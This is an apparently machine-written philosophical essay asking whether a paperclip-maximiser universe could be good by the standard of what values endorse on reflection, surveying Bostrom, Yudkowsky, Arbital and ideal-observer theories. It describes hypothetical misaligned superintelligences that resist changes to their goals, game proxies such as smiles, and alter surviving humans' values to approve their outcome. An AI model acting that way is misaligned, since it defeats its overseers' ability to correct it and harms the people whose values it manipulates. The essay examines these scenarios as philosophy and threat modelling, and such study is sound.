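# Whether an outcome reached without regard for value can be vindicated by what values endorse on reflection

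## The question and its terms

A paperclip maximiser is an imaginary machine whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as it can. In the usual telling, it is far more intelligent than any human and uses that intelligence to take control of matter, on Earth and then beyond, until everything within reach is either a paperclip or equipment for making paperclips. People do not survive, and writers on artificial intelligence treat the result as a standard example of a future with nothing good in it.

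Some theories of value make that verdict less certain. They hold that what is good is whatever our values would endorse after ideal reflection, and nobody has finished reflecting. So it seems that a future that looks worthless today, even the paperclip universe, might turn out to be good, though the process that produced it took no account of value.

### Where the example comes from

In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2003) used paperclips in two examples. The first shows that a machine's motives need not resemble human ones. A superintelligence could have a completely arbitrary goal, such as making paperclips, and would resist any attempt to change it. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, later called the independence of intelligence and goals the orthogonality thesis. In the second example, a "well-meaning team of programmers"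 makes a big mistake in designing the machine's goals, and the machine starts turning the Earth, and then growing portions of space, into paperclip factories. Bostrom's purpose was practical, since he thought the first superintelligence might be able to thwart anyone who tried to stop it, and so the goal its designers gave it at the start would matter a great deal.

Wikipedia credits the paperclip example to Bostrom, while a commenter on the discussion site LessWrong credits it to a message that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher on the dangers of AI, sent on 11 March 2003. The two men drew different lessons from the example, which matters more here than who came first. According to the Alignment Forum's wiki entry *Squiggle Maximizer (formerly "Paperclip maximizer")*, many readers took the story to be about people who ask a machine for paperclips and get what they asked for. Specialists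 call this an outer alignment failure, meaning that the humans specified the wrong goal. Yudkowsky has since said that he meant an inner alignment failure, in which the humans intend one goal but the machine's internal processes settle on another that looks completely arbitrary from outside.

In October 2022 Yudkowsky complained on Twitter about the misreading of the paperclip example. A puzzled LessWrong user, No77e, responded in January 2023 with a post called *What's wrong with the paperclips scenario?*, pointing out that nearly every popular introduction to AI risk used the example in the way Yudkowsky was now rejecting. One commenter explained that "molecular squiggles", Yudkowsky's later example, fit his meaning better because nobody would ask for squiggles, but a machine might end up producing something like them if it had learned its goal imperfectly and then pursued it to the limit.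 Another commenter worried that readers would dismiss the danger because no one will ever build a paperclip maximiser.

Whether the example is realistic doesn't matter for a question about value. Changing it from paperclips to squiggles still helps, because paperclips hold paper together and someone once wanted them, which distracts from the question. A squiggle has no use, and no one admires it or chose it, even by mistake.

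Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems pursue what people intend), gives the machine a precise definition. In Arbital's *Paperclip maximizer*, the agent always takes the action that it expects to lead to the most paperclips, and its score counts each paperclip for as long as it lasts. If paperclip *i* exists for *tᵢ* seconds, the total score is

U = t₁ + t₂ + … + tₙ

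summed over every paperclip in the lifetime of the universe. Ten paperclips that last a year each are worth as much as one that lasts ten years. Nothing else enters the sum. The machine will do science, gather energy and colonise galaxies, because all of these raise U, and it will do none of them for their own sake. More generally, a *maximiser* is any agent that picks whatever action it expects to produce the most of one thing.

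### Indifferent processes and useless forms

The paperclip maximiser is one example of an *indifferent process*, a process whose course does not depend on whether its results are valuable. Natural selection and erosion are others. An indifferent process can be highly intelligent, and it can produce results that people like. A river that carves a beautiful canyon is indifferent because it would have cut the same channel through the same rock even if canyons were ugly.

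Defining the product is harder. Arbital defines "paperclip" as a configuration of matter that we would see as worthless "even from a very cosmopolitan perspective", where cosmopolitan means broad-minded about strange beings and ways of life. According to the essay *Being nicer than Clippy*, Yudkowsky deliberately used this abstraction to break his readers' temptation to sympathise with the machine ("Clippy") and its preferences. That is a reasonable aim in a warning about AI, but the definition is a poor starting point here because it assumes an answer to the question. If a paperclip is by definition worthless from the broadest perspective we could reach, then no reflection could find value in it.

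The more neutral term *useless forms* refers to arrangements of matter that contain no minds and nothing people now value. The word "now" is there because people may come to value them later.

The condition about minds matters because some imagined paperclip worlds fail it. Venkat Arun, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, describes a world of machines that make paperclips and also form lasting partnerships, with something that functions like love, friendship and hatred, and perhaps with wonder about whether there is iron beyond the solar system. In his account, much depends on whether a central authority keeps enforcing paperclip production. Without one, natural selection would take over among the machines. Such a world may be good or bad, but it has minds in it, so a person could find it appealing without finding anything appealing in paperclips.

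### The argument

With these terms in hand, the argument is short.

1. An outcome is good if values endorse it after suitable reflection.
2. Endorsement concerns the outcome, not how it came about.
3. Nobody yet knows everything that reflection would endorse.
4. So an outcome of an indifferent process may be good, even one that now looks worthless.

"Suitable reflection" in step 1 means *idealisation*, the imagined improvement of a valuer by more knowledge, more argument, more self-understanding and greater consistency. *Reflective endorsement* is approval that survives this improvement. Bostrom made a similar suggestion in 2003, that people unsure how to evaluate an outcome could ask a superintelligence to estimate what they would have concluded after thinking about it for a very long time, with better memories and better minds. Yudkowsky built a theory of rightness on the idea. Arbital's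 *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)* explains that, on this theory, when we ask what is right, we are asking about the output of the logical function we would get by extending our present way of deciding towards more knowledge and better argument.

Step 2 separates an outcome from its history. Two galaxies could match atom for atom from some date onwards, even though careful planners made one and the other is the by-product of a machine pursuing something else. If endorsement concerns outcomes alone, anyone who endorses one galaxy on reflection must endorse the other. A person who cares about provenance, and who would think less of a perfect copy of a painting than of the original, will want to include some of the history in the description of the outcome, which Step 2 does not allow.

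Step 3 follows from Arbital's own account of the theory, which concedes that we cannot run the extrapolation and so must remain uncertain about what is right.

The "may" in step 4 expresses ignorance rather than chance. On Yudkowsky's theory, the verdict of reflection on the paperclip universe is already fixed, just as the trillionth digit of pi is. Someone who has not looked up that digit can still properly say that it may be a 7, because they don't know what it is.

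The conclusion could mean at least three things. It could mean that the paperclip universe is *conceivably* good, in the sense that nothing we know strictly rules it out. Someone can accept this and still put the chance at one in a trillion. It could mean that the paperclip universe is *likely* to be good, or at least likely enough to affect what anyone should do, which requires some estimate of how often reflection would approve of such things. Or it could mean that the paperclip universe is *actually* good, which depends on the verdict of reflection and not on anyone's estimate of it. The four steps are worded for the first meaning, but it is easy to move from there to the stronger ones without noticing, because "it might turn out to be good" can express any of them.

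Because we don't know what reflection would endorse, we may overrate an outcome as well as underrate it. Bostrom warned of a "false utopia", a state of affairs that we might now judge desirable but in which things essential to human flourishing have disappeared for good. The paperclip universe of step 4 is proposed as the opposite case, an outcome that looks worthless now but may not be.

### Vindication and justification

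To *vindicate* an outcome is to show that it is good after all, by the standard of what values endorse on reflection. Only the strongest version of this conclusion counts, so showing that a paperclip universe is conceivably good would not vindicate it.

*Justification* applies to acts and processes. Whether an act is justified depends on the reasons available when the agent chose it. Suppose the blunder by Bostrom's programmers happens to produce a world that everyone would endorse after the longest reflection. That world is vindicated, but the programmers still made a reckless mistake, given what they knew at the time. Now suppose a second team takes every precaution anyone could think of and still ends up with a world of paperclips. That team may have been justified, even though its result is a catastrophe. Whether results should affect our judgement of the people responsible is the problem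 philosophers call moral luck.

The idea of justification hardly applies to some indifferent processes. Nobody chose natural selection, for example, so there is no decision to assess. But we can assess a person who starts a similar process, or who could stop one and does not.

Whether the people who live afterwards approve of an outcome is a separate question from whether it is good and whether anyone was justified in bringing it about. People may come to approve of an outcome that is bad or that nobody was justified in bringing about, and they may resent one that is good. We can easily mistake "they are all glad it happened" for an answer to the other two questions.

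### Three judges

Step 1 refers to values without specifying whose. They could be those of the people who existed before the process ran, the people who exist after it, or the maximiser itself. In the paperclip case, the answer depends on whose values are meant.

The *initial standard* is the idealised values of the people who exist before the outcome, held fixed whatever happens to those people later. Yudkowsky expects this standard to condemn a universe that human values no longer shape. In an essay published on Read the Sequences, he writes that such a universe would be "moral noise" rather than alien and beautiful. Arbital's *Cosmopolitan value* defends the same expectation against the charge of narrow-mindedness. The AI researchers it speaks for say they would be happy with a weird intergalactic civilisation of non-organic beings who enjoyed their daily lives in ways no human could follow.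 But they predict that anyone who really understood a paperclipped universe would be as horrified as they are. They regard their dispute with more relaxed observers as a factual one about what a paperclip maximiser would do, not a disagreement about how far to widen the circle of concern. These judgements are predictions about what people would conclude on reflection, made by people who have not completed that reflection.

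The *later standard* consists of the values, idealised or not, of whoever exists once the process has run. In the pure paperclip case no one exists by then, so the later standard cannot be used to judge the outcome, and the absence of complaints does not count as approval.

A small change to the story reverses this. Bostrom expected a superintelligence to develop, among other technologies, fine-grained control of human mood, emotion and motivation. Suppose the machine keeps a few thousand people alive and uses this control to make them find paperclips the most moving sight in the universe. Their approval would be sincere, and it might even survive their careful reflection if the alteration went deep enough.

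The maximiser ranks the paperclip universe above every alternative, and further thought would not change that ranking. It would expect giving up its goal to result in fewer paperclips, so by its present goal the change would be bad. Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis* compares this to offering Gandhi a pill that would make him want to kill people. He refuses it because he does not want people killed.

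It is less clear whether the maximiser's ranking counts as endorsement. Arbital describes two views. On the simpler one, "makes more paperclips" fills the role in the machine's reasoning that "is better" fills in ours, so the machine has a rival value system of a kind. Arbital favours a deeper view, on which the machine only ever works out matters of fact, namely how many paperclips an action would produce and which action would produce more. It never considers what is better or what is justified. If it takes someone apart for their atoms, it expresses no opinion about the worth of that person's life, and observers learn nothing from the act about what is good or justified.

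So the same universe is probably dreadful by the initial standard. It can't be judged by the later standard, unless the machine has changed the survivors' values, in which case it is wonderful by that standard. The machine itself either considers the universe ideal or doesn't evaluate it at all.

If any values would do for step 1, and the maximiser has values, the conclusion follows too easily. The paperclip universe would be good because the paperclip maximiser's values endorse it, and so would any other universe that some possible mind would rank first. Yudkowsky's theory blocks this by tying "right" to the values the actual speaker has when using the word. Arbital illustrates this with another pill, one that would make you think it right to murder children. It would be a mistake to reason that the murders will be fine once you have swallowed it, because the pill would change your aims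 but not what is right. On this reading, the initial standard decides what is good, and the argument makes the surprising claim that a universe of useless forms may be good by the values of the very people who now see no value in it.

### Three ways of agreeing

Suppose that a process runs and that some judge, after reflection, endorses the result. There are three ways this could have come about.

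The judge's endorsement of the outcome could be a *coincidence*. The process was directed at one thing, the judge values another, and the outcome happened to satisfy both.

The process could *track value*, as a good gardener does by adjusting the work according to whether it improves the garden. A machine that had learned what people value and adjusted its actions accordingly would do the same on a larger scale. Such a process is not indifferent to value, so its success does not support step 4.

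Or the process could shape those who judge its outcome. The machine that teaches its survivors to love paperclips is an obvious case. Natural selection may have done the same thing slowly. Arun observes that mere replication gave rise to consciousness, science, friendship, music "and everything else we value". Those who judge these results favourably got their capacity to value things from the same process.

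One can tell these apart by asking what would have happened if the judge's values or the path of the process had been different. If the judge had valued other things, and the same process would still have reached the same result, which the judge would now dislike, the agreement was a coincidence. If the process would have changed course to suit those other values, it was tracking value. If the process had taken another path, and the judge's values would have changed along with the result so that the judge ended up just as pleased, the process was shaping the judge.

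Some processes appear to track value for a while without doing so. The Alignment Forum's entry gives Yudkowsky's example of a machine built to maximise smiles because smiles are a sign of human happiness. As long as people smile mostly when they are happy, the machine's actions fit human values, and an observer could easily conclude that it is responding to happiness. But it responds only to the number of smiles, which it could increase more easily by tiling the galaxy with tiny smiling faces.

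## What it means for values to endorse something on reflection

A machine that covers the galaxy with tiny smiling faces goes wrong because its designers mistook a visible sign of value for value itself. Requests and present desires are also imperfect signs, since people often want things only because they are misinformed. Philosophers have therefore looked for a better judge, someone without the ignorance and confusion of actual people. Step 1 of the argument is that what is good is what such a judge would approve.

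### Idealised judges

Five versions of the idea recur in the literature, and each reduces to a short biconditional, a statement of the form "one thing holds if and only if another does":

- Roderick Firth: an act is right if and only if any ideal observer would approve of it.
- Richard Brandt: a thing is good if and only if people would desire it after full exposure to the relevant facts and to logic.
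- Peter Railton: a thing is part of your good if and only if a fully informed and rational version of you would want the actual you to want it.
- David Lewis: something counts as a value if and only if people like us would tend to value it in ideal circumstances.
- John Rawls: a moral principle is sound if and only if we would still accept it once our principles and our judgements about particular cases had come to fit one another.

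Such theories appeal partly because they promise to solve a puzzle about motivation, which Michael Smith sets out at the start of the symposium *Dispositional Theories of Value* (Smith, Lewis and Johnston 1989). Judging an act right seems to express a belief, but it also seems to bring some motive to do the act. Motives involve desires, and on the Humean view of the mind that Smith accepts, beliefs and desires are distinct. If rightness is a matter of what we would desire under suitable conditions, the gap between them narrows, because the belief is already about desires. In Smith's view, someone who holds that belief but has no motive at all to do the act is then irrational.

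Kawall notes that philosophers have read both Hume and Adam Smith as ideal observer theorists, and describes Firth's 1952 paper as perhaps the best-known explicit defence of the theory. According to a summary from EPFL, Firth's observer knows every non-moral fact, can picture all of them, is disinterested, dispassionate and consistent, and is normal in every other respect. Firth left moral facts out of the observer's knowledge because including them would have made the definition circular. The requirement of normality matters more than it may seem, because a paperclip maximiser could be very well informed, perfectly consistent and dispassionate, and it doesn't favour one person over another. If it fails to be an ideal observer, the likeliest reason is that it isn't normal, which presumably means that it isn't like us.

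Brandt began as an ideal observer theorist and later turned to people's own desires. He defined "good" as "rational to desire", and counted a desire as rational if it would survive "cognitive psychotherapy", in which the person goes over the relevant information repeatedly and vividly. Loeb (1995) quotes Brandt's description of this standard as "maximal criticism and correction by facts and logic". Velleman (1988) explains that an effect of this process counts only if the information acts on particular desires through its content. Losing your desire for doughnuts because of what you learn in a nutrition lecture counts, but losing your appetite altogether because of the lecturer's droning voice doesn't.

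What a well-informed person wants may be no use to the person he would otherwise have been. A labourer with no schooling learns little about his own good from hearing that a version of him who had mastered mathematics would spend his evenings proving theorems. Railton's account avoids this problem by making the informed self an adviser. A+ is a version of person A who has complete and vivid knowledge of A's psychology and circumstances and makes no mistakes in choosing means to ends. We ask what A+ would want A to want, and ignore what A+ wants for himself. Rosati (1995) uses the label "Ideal Advisor" for Railton's account and for those of Sidgwick, Rawls and Brandt. Murphy (1999) points out, however, that of Sidgwick, Brandt and Railton, only Railton appeals to second-order desires (desires about what to desire). In *Facts and values* (2003, first published in 1986), Railton considers only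 non-moral goodness, such as what kinds of life are good to lead, and leaves out moral and aesthetic value.

Lewis uses second-order desires differently. Nolan (2021) explains in *What Would Lewis Do?* that, for Lewis, to value a thing is to desire to desire it, so a smoker who wishes he didn't want cigarettes desires them without valuing them. On Lewis's account, a thing is valuable if we would be disposed to value it under ideal conditions, which means fully imagining what it would be like. "We" refers to whoever shares the speaker's relevant dispositions, which in the extreme case may be only the speaker.

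In Rawls's method of reflective equilibrium, an ordinary person starts with some principles and some judgements about cases, notices where they conflict, and revises whichever seems less secure until the conflicts are gone. Rawls offered this as a way of justifying principles. Some theorists go further and treat the end state as what makes a thing valuable, and step 1 depends on this stronger claim.

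### How much reflection can change

Whether any of these judges could come to approve of paperclips depends partly on what idealisation can change. A blog post, *Can Railton Avoid the Conditional Fallacy?* (2007), raises this question as an objection to Railton. A+ has more information than A and is better at choosing means. If those are the only differences, A+ must share A's ultimate desires, the ones A has for things in themselves. A person with no ultimate desire that paperclips would satisfy could then learn every fact and still find nothing good in a universe of paperclips.

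On a more permissive reading, information can cause new ultimate desires, and those count too. A commenter on the post defended this reading, and the post's writer reported that Railton had said much the same in conversation.

The permissive reading has strange consequences. Suppose a quirk of human psychology meant that learning all the facts about snails would trigger an ultimate desire to count blades of grass. The post's writer thought this would only reveal something "buggy" in us, because a new desire has authority only if it follows rationally from the information and isn't merely caused by it. The commenter accepted that counting grass would then be in our interest, but saw little reason to think we are like that. The commenter added that informed agents would also know how they had acquired the desire, and might form a contrary desire strong enough to override it.

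A taste for paperclips acquired through reflection would probably resemble the taste for counting grass, so the dispute bears directly on step 3. If idealisation leaves ultimate desires alone, we are unsure of its verdict only because we are unsure about facts and means, and learning more about those is unlikely to show that a paperclip universe is good. If idealisation lets in any desire that information would cause, such a surprise is more likely, but it is harder to see why anyone should care about the result.

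### Why "because" matters

*Idealising subjectivism* is the view that a thing is valuable for a person if and only if, *and because*, that person would have favourable attitudes towards it after idealisation. The "because" distinguishes this view from its main rival, realism about value, which holds that things are good or bad independently of anyone's attitudes. Realists can agree that ideal agents would approve of exactly the good things, but they think that ideal agents approve of kindness because kindness is good and ideal agents can know that it is.

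The disagreement goes back to Plato's *Euthyphro*, in which Socrates asks whether the gods love what is pious because it is pious, or whether it is pious because they love it. *Ideal Decisions* (2005), a blog post, raises the same question about ideal agent theories. It asks whether something is in my best interests because my idealised self would choose it, or whether he would choose it because it is in my best interests.

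Biconditionals can't settle this, because they are too easy to find. A thing is square if and only if a perfect detector of squares would register it as square, but the detector doesn't make it square. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fitting Attitude Theories of Value* illustrates realism with the shape of a tennis ball, which looks spherical because it is (roughly) a sphere. The ball's colour suits the subjectivist better, since one can say with some plausibility that the ball is yellow because of how it looks to normal people in ordinary light.

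Lewis takes the subjectivist side. In *Dispositional theories of value* (1999), a reprint of his part of the symposium, he describes his theory as one that "reduces facts about value to facts about our psychology". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Moral Sentimentalism*, this approach is attractive because it needs no special faculty for perceiving moral facts, and because it can explain why some moral standards are correct (people would endorse them from the relevant perspective) instead of treating their correctness as a brute fact.

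Vindication therefore means something different for subjectivists and realists. Suppose that human beings would approve of the paperclip universe after ideal reflection. According to the subjectivist, that universe is then good for them, and they could all be wrong about this only if their reflection had stopped too early or gone astray. The realist can hold that they might all be wrong anyway, because approval by ideal agents is evidence of goodness, and the strength of that evidence depends on how reliably reflection leads people to the truth about value. A realist can still use the four-step argument, but only by weakening step 1 to "an outcome is *probably* good if values endorse it after suitable reflection" and defending the "probably".

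If realism is true, the paperclip universe might also be good although no amount of human reflection would ever favour it, or worthless although all human reflection would. Subjectivism rules out both possibilities, but subjectivists must say what makes one idealisation better than another when there is no independent truth for it to reach, and critics doubt that anyone can do this without circularity. Analysing value in terms of our responses also does not guarantee that anything would draw the required response. Smith allows that someone could accept the analysis and still conclude that no moral judgement is true.

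### Extrapolated volition

Yudkowsky's theory of extrapolated volition belongs to the same family, although he developed it to answer the practical question of what goal to give a machine. In his opening example, a friend asks you to bring orange juice from the refrigerator. You find only lemonade and bring that, because you think your friend would have asked for it if he had known what was in there. You have taken a model of your friend's mind, corrected one of its beliefs and worked out what the corrected mind would decide.

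The lemonade case involves one small fact. The full theory extends a mind in three directions:

- *Knowledge.* The mind gains true beliefs about the world and about what its choices would lead to.
- *Arguments.* It considers more of them and judges better which are valid. A man who wants revenge on the Capulets might give it up after a long talk about what revenge does to civilisations over time.
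- *Self-understanding.* It sees its own workings, and gains some self-control. A campaigner against green shoes, who thinks he acts from the goodness of his heart, might change his mind on seeing how much bitterness he feels towards the people who wear them.

What the extended mind would decide is the person's extrapolated volition and so, on this theory, what that person means by "right".

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) proposed carrying out the procedure for humanity as a whole and building the first superintelligence to act on the result. Someone could accept this proposal about what to build without accepting the theory of rightness, or accept the theory without the proposal. The collective volition is what we would wish "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and had developed further in one another's company. Yudkowsky includes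 the last condition because people change through dealing with each other, and we don't want a forecast of what each of us would become in isolation.

Yudkowsky illustrates the clause about "the people we wished we were" with an example. Fred decides to kill Steve and says it's because Steve hurts people. In fact Fred hates Steve, and the reason he gives is a rationalisation. But Fred also believes hatred is never a good reason to kill, hopes to become someone who doesn't hate, and will hold to that hope more strongly as he matures. A Fred with less hatred would be horrified at the plan. So Yudkowsky leaves the murder out of Fred's volition, even though Fred has decided to commit it.

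Yudkowsky would combine individual volitions by weighing their strength and clarity, not just counting them, so a weak and confused preference shared by 60% of humanity might lose to a strong and clear one held by 10%. He also names three ways an extrapolation can be unreliable. *Spread* is unpredictability in where it ends up, *muddle* is self-contradiction, and *distance* is how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as they are now. At short distance, they would agree once someone explained it. At medium distance, they would need a long education first, and at long distance, they would find the result incomprehensible.

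If reflection did favour a universe of paperclips, that verdict would surely be far removed from our present thinking. Yudkowsky says that Fred, a hunter-gatherer who may not know what a paperclip or a solar system is, would still not want anyone to create an AI that filled the solar system with paperclips. Under Yudkowsky's proposal, when we can't understand the reasons for advice, advice to refrain from something deserves more trust than advice to do it. Suppose our remote future selves have an 80% chance of attaching enormous value to cheesecake, for reasons we can't grasp. That may not be a good reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake now, but it probably is a good reason to stop anyone from destroying the cheesecakes that exist.

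The rule would forbid converting the galaxy into paperclips based on a forecast that we would eventually approve. The conversion would therefore be unjustified, but the rule leaves open whether its result would be good.

### Apples and pills

If a theory derives value from people's minds, it seems that someone could change what is valuable by tampering with those minds. Yudkowsky responds by comparing rightness to numbers.

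Six apples lie on a table. None is labelled "6", yet there are six of them, and there would still be six with nobody in the room. People can miscount them and later correct themselves. A drug that made everyone see seven would not add an apple. If our ancestors had evolved differently, human brains might compute something other than a count when people looked at the table, but the number of apples would be the same. If a superintelligence worked out how many grains of sand you would think were on a beach, given all its knowledge and very fast thinking, you could learn something true about the beach from the answer.

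On Yudkowsky's theory, rightness is the output of a function in the same sense, though a far more complicated one. The function covers what people value now and the arguments that would change their minds. A person's mind determines which function the word "right" refers to, but not what that function yields for a particular act. The theory therefore takes an unusual position on the "because" clause. Our attitudes explain why "right" refers to this function and not to a count of paperclips, but given that meaning, killing is wrong because somebody dies, and it would be wrong whatever anyone came to feel about it.

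The comparison also limits how far ignorance about value can support the argument. Someone who often miscounts and doesn't know what numbers ultimately are can still be sure that the number of apples on the table is not a paperclip. Likewise, people may know enough about value to rule out some answers before they finish reflecting.

The murder pill tampers with your mind by changing your aims, but it does not change what is right. Yudkowsky's essay *The Meaning of Right* explains why by distinguishing a two-place function from a one-place function. Suppose V(*m*, *x*) is the verdict that mind *m* would reach on outcome *x* after idealisation. Fixing *m* as your actual mind, *m₀*, gives a one-place function, V(*m₀*, *x*), which varies only with the outcome. If you swallowed the pill, you would have a different mind, *m₁*, and V(*m₁*, killing) might well be favourable. But when you ask now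 whether killing would be right in that world, you are asking about V(*m₀*, killing), which the pill does not change. Your altered self would kill people, but would be acting on something other than what you call right.

In these terms, the initial standard fills the first place with the minds that existed before the process ran, and the later standard fills it with those that exist afterwards. The opinions of these minds can still change, because V already includes the effects of learning and argument. People who once thought it right to enslave defeated enemies could therefore have been wrong under their own initial standard, if the arguments against slavery would have persuaded them.

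Even Railton's adviser needs a fixed point of reference, as an example in the 2007 post shows. Suppose A's strongest desire is never to become stupider than he was, and he would rather die than let that happen. A+ shares this desire. If A+ considers what he would want if he found himself in A's condition, he will want to die, because becoming A would make him much stupider. This is terrible advice for A, who has not become any stupider. The post suggests two repairs, both of which tie the desire back to the actual A. A+ could treat the desire as one never to be stupider than *A*, or he could reason as if he were, and always had been, in A's condition.

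### A standard that moves with the person

The alternative is a moving standard, on which an outcome is good at a given time if the people alive then would endorse it after reflection. On this standard, a pill that made people endorse murder on reflection would make murder right, and a person could reason in advance that he should take it because it would make his future killings good.

Few philosophers would defend that conclusion, but a theory that ties value to our psychology can lead towards it. Lewis considers whether his own theory implies that different things would have been values if we had been differently disposed. He answers, "Not quite – but it comes too close for comfort."

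One argument for the moving standard is that the people who live with an outcome have a claim to judge it. A woman of sixty may reasonably deny that the values she had at twenty, however idealised, should settle whether her life has gone well. Yudkowsky's version also faces this difficulty, because it fixes "right" for each person at a single moment. At sixty, she may use the word for a slightly different function than she did at twenty, and on his theory neither use is mistaken.

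The moving standard can fail when we compare outcomes that produce different people. Suppose outcome *x* would produce people who prefer *x* to *y* on reflection, and outcome *y* would produce people who prefer *y* to *x*. Each outcome's inhabitants would approve of it, so the standard gives us no way to choose between them. The inhabitants could also condemn whichever outcome they received, like the person Yudkowsky uses to illustrate muddle, who wouldn't want a banana if he got one and would complain indignantly if he didn't. The initial standard avoids both problems because it uses the same minds to judge both outcomes.

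The two standards diverge sharply when an outcome alters people. In the case of the machine that keeps a few thousand survivors and makes them love paperclips, altering the survivors improves the outcome by the moving standard, and it may be far easier to change what people want than to give them what they wanted. By the initial standard, the survivors' love of paperclips is one more fact about the outcome for the original people to weigh. They might count it somewhat in the outcome's favor, since they probably care whether the survivors are content, but they would also care about how the survivors became content and about everything that was lost.

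The initial standard allows some changes to a person's values. If Fred safely removed his hatred of Steve, he would become a different Fred with different desires, but the earlier Fred would endorse the change on reflection. The pill fails the same test because nobody who understood it and cared about other people would want to become a murderer.

The drawback of holding the standard fixed is that it favours whoever comes first. If the ancient Greeks had built a superintelligence and given it the values they held at the time, it might have arranged for many glorious deaths in battle. Idealising their values first might have prevented this, if longer reflection would have led them to something like our view. But suppose the wisest Greeks, knowing everything, would still have prized a glorious death above a long and comfortable life. Then the peaceful parts of the modern world are a decline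 by their initial standard, though an improvement by ours, and neither side has made a mistake that the other could point out.

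## Could reflection endorse a universe of useless forms?

The Greeks who would still prize a glorious death after endless reflection care about honour. Most people today also think honour is worth having, though they disagree with those Greeks about how much. Endorsing a universe of paperclips would require a far bigger change in values, and the four-step argument relies on ignorance to allow for it. On that argument, people have been wrong about value before, so they may be wrong now, and so, for all anyone knows, paperclips may be all that matters. We can easily accept that we may be wrong now, but it doesn't follow that we could be wrong by that much.

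### Frankena's list

Yudkowsky's reply starts from a list of goods in the philosopher William Frankena's *Ethics* (second edition, 1973). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* calls it one of the most comprehensive lists of things valuable in themselves that anyone has suggested. The Alignment Forum reprints it as *William Frankena's list of terminal values*. The list opens with life, consciousness and activity, and includes health, pleasure, happiness, knowledge, wisdom, virtue, love, freedom, security, achievement, novelty and honour. It also includes the just sharing of goods and evils, and beauty, though only "in objects contemplated".

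Nobody has to think the list is correct. A hedonist would cut it down to pleasure, and someone else might add wilderness. The first part of the reply concerns how far such doubts can stretch:

1. Many things on the list seem good, and people are fairly confident about a number of them.
2. If paperclips were the only good, all those judgements would be false, and so would the judgement that a paperclip has no value in itself.
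3. Our actual uncertainty about value isn't wide enough to cover so many errors at once.
4. So we can be unsure what belongs on the list and still be pretty sure that it does not consist of paperclips alone.

This seems right, but the four-step argument requires less. If paperclips were just one more entry on the list, a universe of nothing but paperclips would have some value, and so would be better than an empty universe. It would be better than the world it replaced only if the paperclips were worth more than everything lost, but there would be a great many of them. The Earth's mass would make about 6 × 10²⁷ small paperclips, at about one gram each. If their value simply adds up, each would need to be worth only a little over a billionth of a billionth of a human life for them to outweigh the eight billion people now alive. Few of us could claim to have ruled out such a small value by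 introspection.

However, the same matter could support people instead. If each person needed 70 tonnes of it, counting food, soil and machinery, a paperclip would have to be worth one seventy-millionth of a life to be as good a use of the matter, which is about ten billion times as much. So Yudkowsky's reply needs a further premise, that a paperclip is worth nothing in itself or too little to compete with other uses of the matter. This premise goes beyond saying that paperclips are not the only good, though most people would grant it at once.

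The second part of the reply addresses a sceptic who distrusts every particular judgement about value and asks for the right *method* for finding out what is good. The reply is that perhaps the right method is whichever one would lead to the most paperclips. In *The Meaning of Right*, Yudkowsky gives an earlier version of this answer, addressed to his younger self, who believed he knew nothing about morality and distrusted any moral belief that looked self-serving. Yudkowsky asks why, if he really knew nothing, he wasn't following the rule "Do whatever Emperor Ming says", Ming being the villain of the *Flash Gordon* comics. To reject that rule, he needed some idea of what morality is like. His policy of discarding whatever seemed unjustified also relied on a standard of justification, which he would have had no reason to trust if he knew nothing about morality.

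The first premise here is that anyone who doubts their values must use some standard to tell better methods from worse. This is hard to deny, since without a standard they would have no reason to doubt anything. The second premise is that the standards people actually use rule out the paperclip method. This is a claim about human beings, and it looks true, because people who don't already want paperclips have no reason to choose that method.

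Knowing that value passes from ends to means doesn't help here, because that principle is compatible with any goal. Yudkowsky noticed that he never questioned it, even in his sceptical years. If we should save a child on the railway track, and flipping a switch would save the child, then other things being equal we should flip the switch. A paperclip maximiser reasons the same way about getting steel to make paperclips. The reply therefore has to rely on knowledge about which goals are worth having.

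### The meaning of "good" and confidence in present values

Part of that knowledge might come from the meaning of "good". Yudkowsky says that some things are "baked into the question" when people ask about morality rather than toaster ovens. In *Rethinking the Moral Problem*, Michael Smith recalls once making a similar assumption. He thought it a conceptual truth that moral views have "a vaguely bounded content", and that the boundary was vague enough to be neutral between utilitarianism and deontology. He has given up the neutrality, and now thinks that basic metaphysics favours a deontological theory. If there is such a boundary, someone who announces that only paperclips matter has changed the subject rather than put forward a surprising moral view.

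Even if "good" cannot properly apply to a universe of paperclips, the sceptic can drop the word and ask whether people would come to care about paperclips above everything else if they thought for long enough. That is a question about human minds, and no definition settles it. Step 1 of the argument depends on what people would endorse, so appealing to the meaning of "good" does not remove the doubt.

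Confidence in our present values is better support, because human reflection starts from those values, which makes them evidence of where it will go. Parfit (2011), in *On what matters*, writes that on all plausible theories everyone's well-being consists at least partly in being happy and avoiding suffering. Philosophers can accept that and still argue indefinitely about the rest of Frankena's list.

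The obvious objection is that people have been confident and wrong. Yudkowsky's standard example is slavery, in which owners went from seeing no value in the lives of slaves to seeing value in them. That should lower anyone's confidence, but the owners already thought that some human lives mattered and had to change their minds about whose did. It's much harder to find a society that reasoned its way from caring about people to caring only about some object with no connection to them. People have died for flags and relics, but they took these to stand for a country or a saint.

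The list's twenty entries give only limited support because they are not independent. The judgements behind them all come from human minds, so a single deep fault could have corrupted many of them together.

### Coherent eccentrics

Philosophers have invented people with absurd or horrible values who make no mistake of fact or logic. At first sight, these characters suggest that reflection could endorse anything.

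The mildest comes from Derek Parfit's 1995 *Interview* with the magazine *Cogito*, which describes a man who cares equally about every part of his future except future Tuesdays, which don't matter to him at all. Given a choice between mild pain on Monday or Wednesday and great agony on Tuesday, he chooses the agony, knowing how much it will hurt. Parfit says the man still has a reason not to prefer the agony, which is that it will be much worse.

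Allan Gibbard imagines an ideally coherent Caligula, who wants above all to make other people suffer and whose aims fit together perfectly. Sharon Street, who thinks that what matters depends on the valuer's standpoint, defends such characters in a 2009 paper, *In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference*. On her view, coherent eccentrics care about different things than we do, but they aren't making a mistake, because there is no independent fact for them to have missed.

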